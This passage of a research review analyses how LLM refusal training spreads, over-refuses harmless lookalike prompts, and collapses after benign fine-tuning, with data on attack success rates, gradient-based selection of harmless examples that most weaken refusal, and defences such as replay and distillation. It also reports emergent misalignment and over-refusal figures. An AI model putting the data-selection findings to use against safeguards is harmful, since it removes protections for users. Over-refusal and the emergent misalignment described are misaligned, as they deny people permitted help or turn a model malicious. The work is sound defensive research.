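$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})\cdot g_{\text{harm}}$$

Here *g*<sub>harm</sub> is the average loss gradient on harmful prompts paired with refusals, while *g*<sub>refuse</sub> and *g*<sub>help</sub> are the loss gradients for refusing and for answering the harmless prompt. Unlike the kernel size that Lu and colleagues measured, this quantity can be positive or negative. Chen and colleagues found that *g*<sub>harm</sub> was more similar to *g*<sub>refuse</sub> than to *g*<sub>help</sub>, so training on harmful prompts tends to push lookalikes towards refusal. Refusals share much of their wording, which would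 make their gradients similar whatever the prompt. But lookalikes had gradients closer to *g*<sub>harm</sub> than ordinary prompts did even when the target was a helpful answer, which is better evidence that lookalikes and harmful prompts share features.

They then changed the training by removing the main directions of the harmful gradients from the updates on lookalikes and pushing the activations of the two groups apart. This improved over-refusal by up to 14.03% in relative terms, and safety by up to 1.20%, compared with the next-best method. Zhang and colleagues instead weighted each harmful training example by its overlap with falsely refused prompts, and also reported a better balance between safety and over-refusal. One earlier defence they tested had reduced attack success to 5.46%, but it also refused 75.96% of harmless lookalikes. These results, and those from the extra training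 stage of Lu and colleagues, suggest that overlap causes some over-refusal, although distance between activations (but not between texts) could also explain them.

Over-refusal depends partly on features other than those behind correct refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment. The direction from answered to falsely refused prompts varied by task and had a cosine of only 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful prompts. The real overlap may be even smaller, because both directions start from the same average for answered prompts.

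Removing the general refusal direction lowered false refusals from 55% to 25%, but correct refusals fell further, from 65% to 20%. Steering separately for each task eliminated false refusals and left correct refusals at 30%, still less than half the original rate. The sample had only 48 falsely refused prompts, all from two tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

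## When later fine-tuning weakens refusal

Companies often fine-tune a released chat model again, for example to summarise conversations or write code. Even if the new data are harmless, the model may then answer harmful requests it used to refuse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a widely used public dataset. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

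The shared features that help refusal transfer zero-shot to new prompts can also help later fine-tuning undo it. A developer who trains a model to refuse in English wants the change to spread to Tajik, but a company that trains a model to summarise conversations doesn't want the change to spread to harmful requests. In the one-step model, a small step towards answering a new-task prompt with activation *h*<sub>task</sub> changes the refusal score of a harmful prompt with activation *h*<sub>harm</sub> in proportion to −*h*<sub>task</sub>·*h*<sub>harm</sub>. If the harmful prompt is at (3, 4), training on a task prompt at (0, 4) lowers the refusal score by 16 units, while training on one at (4, −3) leaves it unchanged.

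The harmful test prompts are the same before and after the new training, so their distance from the safety data can't explain the loss of refusal. The relevant comparison is between the new task and the safety data, or between the old model and the new one.

### Similarity between the safety data and the new task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether safety training lasts longer if its examples are unlike those in the later task. They trained base models to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. For each later task, they ranked the refusal examples by average cosine similarity to the task's examples, using the last token's activation in a model without safety training. They trained separate models on the most similar, the least similar or randomly selected refusal examples, using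 either 1,000 or 5,000 in each case.

Hsiung and colleagues tested later fine-tuning on Alpaca, conversation summaries, 100 requests for lists, and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on Alpaca, 44.7% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe if the 5,000 safety examples had been similar to Alpaca, and 39.7% if they had been dissimilar. The paper reports differences of up to 10.33 percentage points, including one when safety examples were also mixed into the Alpaca data.

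The effect is less clear after accounting for the models' initial safety. The table shows the share of unsafe answers with similar safety data minus the share with dissimilar data. These differences are averaged over both dataset sizes and, after later training, also over all four tasks without added defences.

| Model | Difference before later training | Difference after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 points | 2.6 points |
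| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.5 points | 9.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 points | 4.6 points |

In the 13B and 9B models, most or all of the average difference existed before the later training. The amount of safety data also seems to matter more than its similarity to the task. After Alpaca training, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 32.3% of harmful prompts when its safety training had used the full set of about 7,700 examples. When it had used only 1,000, the rate was at least 45.3%, regardless of how those examples were chosen.

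The experiment doesn't separate distance from overlap either. For activations scaled to length 1, ranking pairs by cosine similarity is equivalent to ranking them by distance. Cosine similarity also includes directions that don't affect refusal, such as those for topic and format.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

Some measures are specific to a training example's effect on refusal. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues, who selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and differed from those of safe ones. Training on them raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift activations along a direction from refusal to compliance. In most of its tests, the 1,000 highest-ranked examples weakened refusal more than examples chosen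 by other methods.

But low gradient similarity doesn't guarantee safety. Guo and colleagues repeated the gradient selection on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different amounts of safety training. The 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety still raised attack success to between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. Under a second selection method, the least-conflicting examples did more damage than random ones in one of the three versions. Gradients therefore partly predicted how severe the damage would be, but did not identify a harmless subset. Even the lowest-ranked examples in a dataset of helpful answers may weaken refusal somewhat.

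Training settings may matter as much as the choice of data. Training on 100 random examples had little effect in He and colleagues' experiment but a very large effect in Guo and colleagues' experiment, which used different models and settings. Guo and colleagues' training also cut accuracy on the MMLU general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of almost a third of the model's margin over guessing. This suggests that the updates were large enough to cause general damage. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the loss of safety to aggressive optimisation settings.

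They also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small adapters:

| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Attack success, full fine-tuning | Attack success, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| 5,000 Alpaca examples | 71.2% | 44.8% |

Distance between the datasets cannot explain the difference within each row. The number of training steps is a further confound, because under full fine-tuning, five passes through the data took 25 steps with 100 examples but 1,250 with 5,000.

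Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason why the initial gradient can be misleading. Let *g* be the new task's gradient. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The second term arises because the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose *g* has no component in the directions on which refusal depends. The first term then does no harm, but the second can still move the weights in those directions, by an amount proportional to *t*². The damage is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows as *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply it by 16, compared with 4 if the initial gradient already pointed in a harmful direction. This result assumes that the second term does move the weights in the directions on which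 refusal depends. Springer and colleagues did not measure whether it does, because the calculation required too much computation.

They did test an overlap score based on the completed change in weights:

$$\mathrm{OS} = \Delta\theta^{T} F\, \Delta\theta$$

Here *F* is the Fisher matrix, the average outer product of each safe answer's log-probability gradient with itself. The score is high when the weights have moved in directions that strongly affect those answers. With full fine-tuning, it separated most datasets that weakened safety from ordinary ones. It did not clearly flag the Alpaca examples selected by gradient or reliably track harm under LoRA. A developer can calculate it without testing the model on harmful prompts, but only after fine-tuning, because it requires the weight changes.

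### Distance between the old and new models

The best evidence for a divergence comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which copies supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. Both methods used the same prompts for each new task, but supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting of earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the outputs of the original model π<sub>0</sub> and the new model π on the new task:

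$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing so that they could test many predictors of forgetting with little compute. They then trained it to answer with any even digit when shown an even digit and any odd digit when shown an odd one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 52% to 55% for the size of the change in activations and 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

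They also tested the relation by intervention. Many sets of labels were equally correct in the digit task, so they calculated which set would change the original network's outputs least, as measured by KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the choice between equally correct labels affects forgetting.

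The KL divergence here measures how far the model's behaviour has moved, not how far apart two datasets are. Both models receive the same inputs, and two training methods can produce different divergences from the same prompts. The measure also depends on the model's features. For a small weight change, the divergence on the new task and on an old one are approximately

$$D_{\text{new}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{T} F_{\text{new}}\,\Delta\theta, \qquad D_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{T} F_{\text{old}}\,\Delta\theta$$

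where each *F* is the Fisher matrix for that task. Suppose training changes one weight by 0.2 and the new task has a Fisher value of 10 for that weight. The divergence on the new task is 0.2. If the old task depends equally on the same weight, its divergence is also 0.2, but if it depends only on other weights, its divergence is 0. Divergence on the new task can therefore predict forgetting only to the extent that the two tasks depend on the same directions in the weights.

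Springer and colleagues' overlap score has the same form as *D*<sub>old</sub>, apart from the factor of ½ and a random projection that makes the score easier to compute. The score approximates how much the model's behaviour on safety examples has changed, so a measure of overlap and a behavioural divergence can be nearly the same quantity.

The relation was weaker in later tests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so KL accounts for 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found moderate positive correlations on one dataset but often negative ones on another. Each correlation used only six points, so its magnitude would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

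*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that divergence on the old task limits how much of that task the model forgets. It adds that controlling the model's behaviour on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old data. Dataset distance may therefore help determine when Shenfeld and colleagues' measure works. Their language-model benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following but not refusal, so it is uncertain how well KL on a new task predicts loss of refusal.

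### The wording of refusals

How well refusal lasts may also depend on the answers used in safety training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models treat stock refusals as outliers because the same unusual answer follows many unrelated requests. In a test on Llama-3-8B, the gradient for a fixed refusal was about as large as for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and eight times as large as for a natural reply explaining why the specific request was harmful.

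Three base models were trained on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with either stock refusals or natural safe replies. Each model was then trained on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this last stage.

| Model | Stock refusals | Natural replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
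| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

In every case, the model trained on natural replies was safer than the one trained on stock refusals, both before and after the later fine-tuning, but it did not always lose less safety. In Llama, the log-odds of a harmful answer rose by 1.7 with stock refusals and 1.0 with natural replies. The rise was the same for both in Mistral and slightly larger with natural replies in Qwen, so most of the final advantage in those two models came from better initial safety.

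Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is high when the original model assigns low probability to the safety-trained model's replies. Its logarithm equals the KL divergence of the safety-trained model from the original plus the safety-trained model's entropy, so perplexity partly measures the distance between the two models' behaviours. Higher perplexity was associated with greater damage from later fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each of the three settings but only 0.28 when they pooled the results. Perplexity may help a developer choose between versions of one model's safety data, but it predicts damage poorly across models.

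### Replaying safety data and preserving the refusal direction

Developers can also protect refusal during the later training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Without protection, average attack success over all six task orders rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama.

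Task order had a large effect. When Llama was fine-tuned on the same three datasets in different orders, the final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. The rate just after training on science questions was 10.4% when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. The distance between the safety data and the science questions would be the same in either position.

They then added 500 safety examples to each task: 350 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones that resembled attacks. One method, replay, trained the model on written refusals and helpful answers. Another, distillation, trained it to match the original model's output scores on the same examples. The table gives averages over three task orders. The over-refusal figures are for difficult OR-Bench prompts, and the cosine is between the final and original refusal directions.

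| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1.000 |
| Mistral, new tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 |
| Mistral, replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1.000 |
| Llama, new tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.891 |
| Llama, replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.827 |
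| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 |

How well a method preserved the refusal direction did not predict which model would be safest. Replay changed the direction slightly more than unprotected training did, yet it gave the lowest attack success. In Llama, removing the direction computed after replay eliminated only 6% of refusals, compared with 71% after distillation, so the replay-trained model must have been refusing partly by other means. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, which helped in Llama but preserved Mistral's tendency to answer harmful requests.

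*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) offers more support for preserving refusal geometry. Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked a small set of refusal directions. As attack success rose, activations on harmful prompts moved away from those directions, and the directions themselves changed. Longer training could explain both the rise in attack success and the changes in geometry, so seeing them together is weak evidence that one caused the other. But they also built a fine-tuning method that penalises changes to activations along the original refusal directions. It kept attack success close to that of the original models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Preserving the directions may therefore be enough to maintain refusal when the original model already refuses well, though replay can produce refusal without preserving them.

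Refusal features can also remain in a model that no longer refuses. After Guo and colleagues trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to reduce attack success to zero. In one version of Llama, starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. They also restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal by copying in the safe model's final-layer activation. This last result is weak evidence of where the failure began, because the final layer's activation almost completely determines the next token.

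### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour far outside its subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Springer and colleagues found a similar effect in two small models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The models' answers to harmful requests were about as harmful as they were after training on explicitly harmful examples. Full fine-tuning on either kind of advice also produced overlap scores similar to those for the explicitly harmful data.

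One explanation is that such training strengthens a feature the model already has. Using a sparse autoencoder, OpenAI researchers found that narrow fine-tuning changed a feature associated with morally bad characters. Strengthening this "persona" feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made fine-tuned models behave better. This is good evidence that an existing feature mediates the change, which explains how training on insecure code could affect answers about other subjects. But Springer and colleagues point out that finding the persona feature requires test questions on which the model already misbehaves, so the method is better suited to diagnosing misalignment than to predicting it.

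The subject of the training data can be a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning weakens refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* compares three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one on general subjects, by how much each weakened a coding model's refusal of malicious requests. The general set weakened refusal most on all three coding benchmarks, with attack success rates of 91.6% to 98.5%, whereas a distance based on subject matter would have predicted that the two code sets would do more.

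The harmfulness of the training data also doesn't fully predict whether fine-tuning will weaken refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless prompts it had previously refused can also make it answer harmful ones, unless it can learn the new answers from a superficial cue.
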